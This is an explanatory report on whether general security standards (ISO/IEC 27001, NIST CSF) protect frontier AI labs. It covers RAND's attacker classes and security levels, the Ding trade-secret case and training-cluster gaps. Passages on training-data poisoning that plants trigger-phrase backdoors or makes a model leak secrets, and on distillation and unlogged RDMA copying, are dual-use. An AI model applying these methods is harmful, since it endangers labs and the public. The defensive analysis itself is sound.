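# Are ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework enough for frontier AI labs?

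## What do ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework require, and what do they prove?

ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) are general standards for information security. Organisations of every size and sector use them to plan how they protect their data and to show others that they have a plan. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish ISO/IEC 27001, and an outside auditor can certify that a company meets its requirements. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the CSF, which is a voluntary list of security outcomes and has no certificate.

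Frontier labs are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their most valuable asset is their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable hardware can run the model. During training, labs also save checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which an interrupted run can resume, so near-finished versions of the model accumulate in storage. A lab cannot cancel stolen weights the way a bank cancels stolen card numbers, and foreign intelligence services have good reason to want them. Whether the general standards are enough for these labs depends first on what the standards require.

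### ISO/IEC 27001, step by step

ISO/IEC 27001 certification covers an information security management system (ISMS), the documented process by which an organisation identifies, treats and reviews its security risks. The current edition, ISO/IEC (2022), sets out its requirements in Clauses 4 to 10, and an organisation that claims conformity must meet all of them. Annex A is a reference list of controls, which are individual technical or organisational safeguards, such as a background check or a rule that two people must approve access to model weights. An organisation may exclude Annex A controls if it justifies each exclusion.

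The organisation first decides which parts of its business the ISMS will cover and records this scope in writing. It has to consider its own circumstances, the requirements of interested parties such as customers and regulators, and its dependence on other organisations, such as cloud providers. The standard sets no minimum scope, so a lab could include the service it sells, exclude the research cluster on which it trains new models, and still hold a valid certificate. Anyone who relies on a certificate should read the scope statement first.

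The organisation then assesses its risks. It sets its own criteria for which risks it will accept, then identifies what could damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information in scope. It names an owner for each risk, estimates the consequences and the "realistic likelihood", and ranks the results. A lab might list the theft of a checkpoint by an employee with access to cluster storage. Repeated assessments must give "consistent, valid and comparable results", so the organisation can't choose its estimates arbitrarily. But the clause doesn't specify which attackers it must consider, or how much weight it must give to harm to people outside the organisation, who could suffer most of the harm if a frontier model were stolen.

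The organisation then decides how to treat each risk and which controls it needs, which can come from any source, including its own designs. It checks these controls against Annex A in case it has missed any. It then produces a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls, the reasons for them, whether each is in place yet, and the justification for every Annex A control left out. Finally, the risk owners approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the controls are working. In the checkpoint example, the lab might require two approvals for any bulk copy, log every read, and accept the risk that two employees collude. The person who accepts that risk works for the lab, and no customer or government has to agree.

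Annex A has 93 controls in four themes. Bright Defense's *ISO 27001*, a vendor's guide, counts 37 organisational controls, 8 on people, 14 physical and 34 technological. Most are one sentence long and don't specify how strict a measure must be. The control on screening, for instance, requires an employer to check candidates' backgrounds before they join and on an ongoing basis, in proportion to business requirements, the sensitivity of the information and "the perceived risks". A lab can therefore stop at references and a criminal-record check unless it perceives a risk of foreign recruitment among its staff, in which case it will take the control to require much more.

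Many people outside the field mistake the 93 controls in Annex A for the standard itself, and apparently some auditors do too. SecAware's *Transition to ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2023), a practitioner's blog post, warns against auditors who insist on Annex A controls that management has judged unnecessary, since management is entitled to that judgement if it has followed its own risk process. The International Accreditation Forum is the worldwide association of the bodies that supervise certifiers. Its *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2023) says the purpose of comparing an organisation's controls with Annex A is to catch necessary controls omitted by accident, and that the comparison might not find any.

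The remaining clauses require the organisation to repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes are proposed or occur, to audit itself, to report the results to top management and to correct any problems it finds. Because a frontier lab's product changes so quickly, the duty to reassess after significant changes may matter more than any single control in the annex.

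### What the auditor checks, and what the auditor does not

In the initial audit, auditors from a certification body first review the company's documents and readiness, then examine whether the system works in practice. The certificate normally lasts three years. IAS (2021), an accreditation body, states in its training slides that surveillance audits must take place at least once each calendar year, except in recertification years, with the first within 12 months of the certification decision. TÜV NORD CERT, a German certifier, uses the same schedule for a range of other ISO management standards.

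Certification audits involve more than paperwork, despite a common complaint. When certificates moved from the 2013 edition to the 2022 edition, IAF forbade certifiers to rely on document review alone, especially for technological controls. It also required them to check the implementation and effectiveness of the new or changed controls that the client had chosen. The rules for ISMS certifiers, ISO/IEC (2024), include an annex of guidance on reviewing Annex A controls in operation. For example, an auditor can ask to see the list of people with access to a storage system, pick several names and check that each person still has a reason to have access.

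The audits are limited in depth, though. For the move to the 2022 edition, which added 11 controls and updated 58, the forum required certifiers to add at least half an auditor-day to a recertification audit, or to spend at least one full day if they combined the check with a surveillance audit or did it separately. Certifiers could spend longer, but time on that scale suits interviews, a review of records and a check of sample settings rather than an attempt to break in, which Clauses 4 to 10 do not require.

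An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is good evidence that, within its stated scope, a company has looked for risks, assigned owners to them, and chosen controls for reasons it can explain. It is also good evidence that an outside auditor, who returns every year, found the system working. Many companies could not show this much. The certificate is not evidence about anything outside the scope, and it doesn't show whether anyone else would accept the risks the company accepts, or which attackers its controls would stop. According to its introduction, the standard is used to assess "the organization's ability to meet the organization's own information security requirements".

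Two labs with identical scope statements can hold the same ISO/IEC 27001 certificate while preparing for different attackers. One might treat theft by a foreign intelligence service as a realistic threat and spend accordingly. The other might judge that no private company can keep such a service out, record the risk as accepted, and concentrate on criminals. An auditor might question the second lab's reasoning and would certainly want to see the risk owner's approval, but the lab can still be certified if its reasoning is documented and consistent with its own criteria.

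### The Cybersecurity Framework

NIST (2024) published version 2.0 of the CSF in February 2024. Earlier versions were titled "Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity", but version 2.0 is for organisations of any kind, and NIST states that it covers AI systems as well as cloud and mobile technology. The framework consists of a core, profiles and tiers.

The core of the NIST framework is a hierarchy of outcomes under six functions. Govern covers strategy, policy, responsibilities and oversight, including of suppliers. Identify covers knowing one's assets and risks, and Protect covers safeguards such as access control and data security. Detect, Respond and Recover deal with an attack as it happens and afterwards. SaltyCloud's *NIST CSF 2.0*, another vendor guide, counts 22 categories within the functions and 106 subcategories within those.

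The CSF lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. Under Govern, one outcome in the risk management strategy category is that the organisation has set out how much risk it is willing to bear, has communicated this and keeps it up to date. A lab that declares itself willing to run a substantial risk of losing its weights to a state achieves this outcome as fully as a lab that declares the opposite. NIST says that the CSF describes outcomes an organisation can aspire to, and that it prescribes neither the outcomes nor how to reach them.

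Organisations use Profiles to turn the list into a plan. A Current Profile records which outcomes the organisation achieves now, or is trying to achieve, and to what extent. A Target Profile records the outcomes it has selected and ranked for the future. NIST suggests five steps: fix the scope of the profile, gather information, write the profile, analyse the gaps between the current and target profiles and draw up an action plan, and carry out that plan and update the profile. Groups with shared interests can publish a Community Profile as a common starting point, and NIST has drafted one for AI. As with ISO/IEC 27001, a company can choose the scope, so a profile may cover the whole organisation or only its financial systems.

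The NIST framework's tiers describe how rigorously an organisation governs and manages its risks, from informal and ad hoc at Partial (Tier 1), through Risk Informed and Repeatable, to agile and continuously improving at Adaptive (Tier 4). They do not measure how well the organisation is protected, so a Tier 4 organisation could still hold model weights that a capable state could steal. By contrast, each of the security levels that RAND, a US research institute, has proposed for AI labs corresponds to a class of attacker.

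NIST does not offer certification for the CSF, and it says the core is not a checklist, because the actions that achieve an outcome vary between organisations. A consultant can assess a company against the CSF, and governments can make its use compulsory, but there is no agreed pass mark and nobody has a continuing duty to reassess the company. When a company says it "aligns with" the CSF, readers learn which vocabulary it uses to organise its security. To learn more, they would need to see the company's CSF profile and, ideally, an outside assessment of its accuracy.

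### The catalogue underneath

Much of the detail missing from the CSF is in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Its current revision has more than a thousand controls and enhancements in 20 families. NIST links the two documents through "informative references", which list the controls that would help achieve each CSF subcategory. NIST cautions that a single subcategory may need many controls.

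The entries are far more specific than those in Annex A, and many contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. For instance, the enhancement on dual authorisation requires two people to approve actions that the organisation chooses, and a lab could write "any export of model weights" in the blank. No organisation is expected to apply the whole catalogue. Federal agencies start from one of three baselines, for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage, and adjust it with overlays, which are sets of additions and changes for a particular kind of system. The baselines therefore grade systems by the harm a breach would do, which is related to the skill of the likely attacker but is not a measure of it.

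Labs also often cite SOC 2 reports in their security claims. A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's opinion on a service provider's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and some also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, usually several months.

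### Where the question came from

In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no public effort to write standards specifically for frontier labs, according to their paper *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). The researchers, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, put 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do to experts to find out which practices already had support. They defined AGI labs as organisations that aim to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They also included Microsoft and Meta because the two companies did similar research. They invited 92 people from labs, universities and civil society, and 51 (55.4%) replied between 26 April and 8 May.

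Two of the statements bear on this question. The first, "Security standards", is that AGI labs "should comply with information security standards", such as ISO/IEC 27001 or the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, and that these standards "need to be tailored to an AGI context". The second, "Military-grade information security", is that labs' information security "should be proportional to the capabilities of their models" and should eventually match or exceed that of intelligence agencies, for example by being "sufficient to defend against nation states". All 51 respondents answered both.

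| Response | Security standards | Military-grade security |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 31 (60.8%) | 30 (58.8%) |
| Somewhat agree | 9 (17.6%) | 15 (29.4%) |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 1 (2.0%) | 2 (3.9%) |
| Somewhat disagree | 0 | 1 (2.0%) |
| Strongly disagree | 3 (5.9%) | 2 (3.9%) |
| Don't know | 7 (13.7%) | 1 (2.0%) |
| **Total agreement** | **40 (78.4%)** | **45 (88.2%)** |
| Mean, from −2 to 2, without "don't know" | 1.48 | 1.40 |

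Agreement was ten percentage points higher for military-grade security than for compliance with standards, almost entirely because more experts answered "don't know" on standards. Among respondents who gave an opinion, 40 of 44 agreed with the statement on standards and 45 of 50 with the one on military-grade security, or about nine in ten each time. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the standards they named as examples were too specific and that this led more people to answer "don't know". With 40 and 45 supporters among 51 people, at least 34, or two thirds, must have agreed with both statements. These experts saw no contradiction in asking labs to comply with general standards and also to aim for a level of security that those standards do not specify.

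The survey's researchers chose respondents for their record in AI safety and governance and did not ask them to explain their answers. The statements gave no dates, so one respondent may have read "should" as "now" and another as "in some years", and the researchers believed that the abstract wording had raised agreement overall. Respondents from the labs agreed less strongly with both statements than those from civil society, with means of 1.27 and 1.28 against 1.70 and 1.73, but the groups were too small for these differences to be statistically significant. The researchers did not ask whether a tailored ISO/IEC 27001 would get a lab to military-grade security. The answers reflect opinion in 2023, when the previous version of the CSF was in use.

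### Three senses of "enough"

The two statements ask for different things, and "enough" can refer to either of them or to a third matter that neither mentions.

"Enough" can refer to content, meaning whether the controls and outcomes cover what a frontier lab has to protect and how its people work. The demand to tailor the standards to an AGI context is about content. The general standards are flexible, since ISO/IEC 27001 lets a company add any control and the CSF lets it write any profile. This flexibility is also a weakness, because a lab that overlooks a risk specific to AI development will get little help from a list that applies equally well to a hospital.

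Whether the standards are enough also depends on how strong a company's controls are, which can only be judged against a particular attacker. Requiring two people to approve access to model weights may stop one resentful employee. The same control may do little against an intelligence service that has recruited two employees or secretly taken over the software that records the approvals. Neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor the CSF specifies an attacker, so complying with them doesn't establish whether the controls are strong enough. A company that wants to find out has to get a threat model from elsewhere.

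The third sense is assurance, the evidence that the protection a company claims exists and works. Assurance is separate from strength. If no outsider has examined a lab's strong defences, governments and customers have only its word for them. A lab might also have a clean certificate for controls that would delay a serious intruder by only a few hours. ISO/IEC 27001 certification provides regular outside evidence about a process and a sample of controls, and a SOC 2 Type 2 report does something similar over a period of months, while the CSF on its own provides none. A lab could get another kind of evidence by hiring skilled attackers to try to steal the weights, but it can hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate without ever having done so.

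## Which attackers does a frontier lab face, and what would stop each of them?

Companies that follow ISO/IEC 27001 or the CSF choose for themselves which attackers to prepare for. To choose well, a frontier lab has to know what it could lose and who could take it.

### What an attacker could take or damage

Besides its weights, a lab has to protect its algorithmic insights (the techniques and know-how that make its models better), its training data, and the integrity of its training runs. Each needs a different kind of protection.

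*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrates on the weights, partly because they combine everything that goes into a model. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief with the weights avoids that expense and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. Frontier models take up terabytes, so copying them out takes time and produces traffic that a lab can watch for. Hardly anyone who works with a model needs to read the whole file, so a lab can keep the weights behind an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs but makes copying hard.

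An algorithmic insight can be short enough to explain over lunch, so limits on outgoing traffic won't do much to protect it. The lab has to limit who knows each insight, although many engineers may need to know it to do their jobs. Labs scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so other people already hold copies. Ordinary data-protection controls suit the private remainder, such as users' conversations, fairly well.

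An attacker can sabotage a training run without stealing anything, for example by planting documents in the training data that make the finished model misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. To defend against this, a lab needs to know who changed its data, code and checkpoints, and needs a trusted record to compare them with. RAND's security levels cover only theft, because RAND left integrity out of scope. But sabotage can also enable theft. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), warns that an attacker might poison training data so that the deployed model later leaks the lab's secrets.

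### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. The classes describe operations rather than organisations because an intelligence service commits far more resources to some targets than to others.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
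| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or the insider's own access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, including spies and specialists in physical entry | One year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
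| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. A lab that can stop an OC4 operation may therefore still be far from able to stop an OC5 operation. According to RAND, the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of priorities.

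RAND puts resentful researchers and criminal gangs together in OC3, though they have little in common, because a robust defence against either costs about the same. The measures overlap only in part, so a lab that has spent its money on keeping out gangs may still be vulnerable to its own staff.

### What each class can do

An attack vector is a method that brings an attacker closer to the weights. RAND lists 38 of them in nine categories:

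- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system altogether
- AI-specific attacks, including distillation, in which the attacker trains a copy on the model's outputs
- gaining unusual access to data or networks, for example by wiretap
- entering premises or handling devices without permission
- attacking through suppliers
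- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and the placing of agents as employees

RAND listed an attack vector if it found evidence that someone had used the vector in a real attack. A vector could also qualify if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several reported cases that were not public.

Experts then helped to estimate how likely a single operation in each class was to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. These are ten of the 38 rows:

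| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting flaws for which a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Discovering existing vulnerabilities in the machine-learning stack | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding additional, less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
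| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Digital access to networks cut off from the internet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The machine-learning stack is the software on which a lab trains and runs its models. An amateur has at most a 20% chance of finding a usable flaw in it, while a leading state that makes the lab a top priority has a more than 80% chance. If the flaw is a zero-day, meaning that the software's maker does not yet know about it, no patch exists, so installing updates promptly does not protect the lab.

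Across the full table, amateurs score 1 on 28 of the 38 vectors and never score above 3, while OC5 operations score 5 on 20. The leading states score 5 on all five human intelligence vectors, which software patches cannot fix. Nine vectors score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for at least one of the state classes, though RAND puts the number at eight in its text. These vectors include armed break-ins and placing agents as employees. A lab that hopes to keep out states needs to include them in its risk assessment, even though a company worried only about criminals could reasonably leave them out.

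### How far to trust the scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts, according to its methods chapter (its conclusion says 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had worked at frontier AI organisations. The others were six government specialists in information security, six prominent figures from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. The group is well informed, but more than half had worked for the kind of organisation that would have to pay for the defences.

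The experts first gave their own estimates. RAND then showed them draft scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could argue with each other. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are a judgement of where opinion centred rather than true averages. People who see a draft score tend to move their own estimates towards it, which may have made the agreement look stronger than it was.

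Experts largely agreed about conventional hacking and about what attackers up to OC3 can do. They disagreed much more about the two state classes, and about physical entry, supply chains and human intelligence. Most agreed that nobody could be very sure about the AI-specific vectors. The scores are therefore least reliable for the attackers and vectors that matter most to a lab worried about states, where a one-point difference probably means little.

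RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with only basic protection, and counted an attack as successful if it directly helped towards the theft. A score of 5 therefore doesn't mean that an attacker has an 80% chance of stealing a frontier model. An attacker who needs three independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, completes all three about half the time. But repeated attempts help the attacker. An attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and the leading states have the resources for many more than ten.

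RAND thinks its estimates are more likely to be too low than too high, because capable states probably have methods that outside experts don't know about. States also reuse their tools, so the cost of developing an attack overstates the cost of using it again. The estimates are from 2024, and RAND marked social engineering and all the AI-specific vectors as liable to change very quickly. Cheap tools that let one amateur work like a skilled team would raise the scores in the left-hand columns first.

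### Five levels of protection

Each of RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed against the attacker class with the same number. For each level, the report describes a benchmark system, a set of measures that experts estimated to be the minimum needed to reach it. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 also has everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Main measures it adds |
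|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Encryption of weights where practical, multifactor authentication, access logs, fairly regular software updates |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunistic efforts | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, monitoring of all copies, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces, approval by several people for sensitive access, an insider-threat programme, attack tests by an elite outside team |
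| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing, integrity tests of employees |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equivalent to that for top-secret information |

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacks that level covers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the attacks SL5 covers. In 2024 RAND judged that no lab could reach SL5 yet, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

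The scores largely determine the level at which a measure first appears. A defence against a vector belongs in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 and 4 for OC3, so defences against bribed staff start at SL3. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A lab at SL2 may be well defended against outsiders attacking over the internet and still have dozens of employees who could each steal its main asset.

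At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted in memory while the processor works on them, so even the machine's administrator can't read them. A hardware limit on output slows theft. If a device can send out no more than one megabyte a second, copying out a one-terabyte model takes more than eleven days, which gives the lab a chance to notice. The experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and almost no burden on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

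Attackers with many zero-days will get through some defences, so the higher levels also require multiple independent security layers: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

The experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2, and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that the number of people with access to the weights be in the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impossible. Because specialists with relevant experience disagree, a lab that claims SL4 or SL5 should explain which measures it relies on and why.

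### What RAND makes of the general frameworks

RAND observes that general frameworks such as the CSF have moved away from fixed security levels towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. Without a shared way to judge threats and results, organisations "can reach wildly different conceptions" of what they need. RAND considers this reasonable, and perhaps beneficial, for companies that mainly bear their own losses, but a problem where a company's security matters to society at large.

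The report also cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure. RAND concludes that the requirements and resources in those sectors do not reliably protect them against states. The CSF was originally written for critical infrastructure, so this is a reason to doubt that it would protect a lab from the same agencies. However, the CSF is voluntary, and some of the weakness may come from companies applying it badly.

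RAND's appendix maps its categories to the CSF, and some of RAND's security levels include government requirements. SL3 calls for the measures in NIST SP 800-171, which covers sensitive government information on contractors' systems. SL4 calls for compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline in the US government's security scheme for cloud services. Each is one entry in a long list of requirements for its level, so RAND treats each as necessary but far from sufficient for that level.

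RAND says its benchmarks should inform security teams' decisions, not override them or serve as a replacement standard. It calls them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and argues that an overly prescriptive list can distract an organisation from its own weaknesses. A lab may reach a security level by other means, or may fall short of it despite meeting every benchmark. A claim to meet SL3 therefore needs the same scrutiny as a claim to align with the CSF, although the SL3 claim at least specifies which attackers the lab says it can stop.

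### Secrets in people's heads

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the method from weights to algorithmic insights, which include better ways to design, train and run a model, and to refine it after the main training run. These insights are worth stealing because they reduce the need for chips. Across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, but a stolen training method can improve every model they build afterwards if they have the chips, data and engineers to use it.

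Twenty experts took part in the project's workshop in May 2025, half of them in person. The report lists 44 attack vectors, most of them carried over from the work on weights. Six are new:

- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside them
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- leaks by former employees
- drawing insights out of people in conversation
- poisoning training data so that a model gives insights away

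A lab can guard a file more easily than an idea, mainly because ideas are smaller. Participants in the workshop pointed out that the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, depends on a mechanism compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An insight's value also seems to have little to do with its size, so the most important secrets are not necessarily the hardest to carry away. A server can log every copy of a file, but nothing records what a researcher tells a friend, and departing employees keep what they know even after the lab deletes their accounts.

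People also leak information accidentally, in conference talks or ordinary conversation. The experts treated human intelligence as the most pressing threat, and judged that even amateurs could exploit several vectors, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. These attacks mostly succeed because of the defender's mistakes. AI tools can also expose information. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might show an engineer material from a project she has no permission to see.

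Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. Each builds on the matching security level for weights, SL1 to SL5. The central measure is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know a whole secret. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal data classification, an insider-threat programme, divided networks and checks on suppliers. ISL4 and ISL5 require measures such as shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. A lab that judged its weights to be the more likely target could protect them at SL4 and its insights at only ISL2.

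Keeping ideas strictly secret disrupts research more than keeping a file strictly secret, because researchers exchange ideas all day. The report doesn't argue that labs should accept this disruption, and it takes no position on which insights they should protect or publish. A high feasibility score in the report may reflect broad agreement among experts more than a high chance of success, because the scores are totals of the experts' yes-or-no answers for each attack vector, converted to a five-point scale.

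### Proven theft and suspected espionage

Prosecutors proved in court that Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019, stole confidential information from the company. According to the indictment, as summarised in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 until May 2023, and downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he left. The files described Google's AI chips, a custom networking component, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training. The charges concerned this infrastructure, not model weights. Prosecutors cited more than 1,000 files in the 2025 indictment and presented evidence of more than 2,000 pages at trial.

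Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding, while still employed at Google, discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then founded one of his own. Prosecutors alleged that he had an intern use his Google badge to make it seem he was at the office while he was in China. His lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

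In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August and upheld the others (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

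The courts have therefore established, subject to the appeal, that an insider stole AI trade secrets, but not that he did it for a state. The acquittal shows only that the prosecution failed to prove what Ding knew or intended; a government body may still have stood to gain. Accounts that predate the acquittal can mislead. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, for instance, announced the jury's verdict almost seven months before the judge reversed half of it.

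In RAND's terms, Ding was an OC3 attacker with very modest means. He needed no zero-day, because his job gave him access to the files and he stored them on his employer's cloud service. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The uploads still went on for almost a year. An insider backed by a foreign intelligence service would presumably be more careful.

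Companies have also lost control of weights through leaks, without any proven spying. In 2024 RAND counted one leading model, or arguably two, whose weights had leaked and could not be taken back, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

Most of the evidence about state attackers comes from what the labs say and do. In November 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the reporting, which cites a person familiar with each company's plans. OpenAI has also put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and Meta keeps other employees out of the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. These steps are expensive and inconvenient,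 so the companies probably take the threat seriously, but the steps are not evidence that anyone has stolen anything.

Anthropic has gone further in a filing with the US securities regulator. It wrote that people "seeking employment under false identities" had already targeted it, and that it expected more of them. Because this is a statement to investors, it carries more weight than an anonymous remark. However, in the passage that Constantin quotes, Anthropic does not say who sent the applicants or whether any of them got a job. The same article mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room and an unproven criminal charge that a Russian stalked employees of Palantir, a data-analysis company.

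The public record probably understates what state attackers do. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Their testimony is hard to check because those attacks remain secret.

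## Where do the general standards fall short in AI development?

A lab that decides to prepare for RAND's upper attacker classes must then choose specific controls. The general standards give good guidance for offices, laptops and ordinary servers, but much less for the clusters where the lab trains its models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) addresses this problem most directly.

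### The gap analysis

The Foundation, a US think tank, examined CSF 2.0, NIST SP 800-53, NIST SP 800-171, ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and several others, including the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. All of them rest on assumptions about how a data centre is laid out, where its operator can enforce rules and what the operator can see. The Foundation looked for where these assumptions fail in a data centre that trains frontier models and has a single owner and a single user.

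This test case leaves out shared clouds, where one customer might break into another's work, and inference, which means running finished models for users. Both would add problems. A real lab has to run inference and often rents its computers, so the list of gaps is probably too short for one.

The Foundation for American Innovation found that the most widely used standards were not written with AI training in mind. It says they work well in their intended settings and many of their controls remain a foundation for any data centre. Labs can either treat a training cluster like an ordinary data centre or improvise their own controls. If they improvise, outsiders have no common basis for judging the result.

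The Foundation compared documents with an architecture and did not try to steal anything from a compliant cluster. The gaps it found are therefore places where a lab gets too little guidance, and a good security team might fill them unaided. NIST staff reached a similar view in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that NIST released for comment in July. The draft compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and concludes that the field lacks established standards of its own. It leaves buildings, power, cooling and personnel to a separate project.

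### Traffic inside the cluster

Much of the security in an ordinary data centre is at the boundary, where firewalls and inspection tools examine the traffic that enters and leaves (north-south traffic). Operators also divide the internal network into segments so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the others.

Training produces mostly east-west traffic, which moves between machines inside the network. Each accelerator (a chip specialised for AI, usually a GPU) works on part of the calculation, and the accelerators must combine their results before the next step. Guo and Tomlinson describe frequent exchanges of this kind, with sudden bursts, across tens of thousands of accelerators. An inspection device in the path would slow the training run unless it could keep up with all this traffic, and strict segmentation would cut connections the run depends on.

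Much of this traffic also bypasses the software that would normally record it. Clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write a second machine's memory without involving the second machine's main processor. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) explains that a machine issues a key when it opens a region of its memory, and anyone who has the key and the address can use the region with no further authentication. An intruder with a leaked key could copy data at high speed, and the security software on the target machine would not log it.

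That paper is about public clouds, and it describes the design as suitable for trusted scientific clusters. A training cluster with a single owner resembles one of these until an insider turns hostile or an outsider gets in. The paper also suggests a partial remedy, in which network cards with their own processors enforce short-lived keys that open only small regions. NVIDIA, which makes the InfiniBand networks common in large clusters, claims in *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* that these networks have central management and several layers of protection built in. NVIDIA has an interest in making that claim, but a network without firewalls in the middle may still have controls at its edges.

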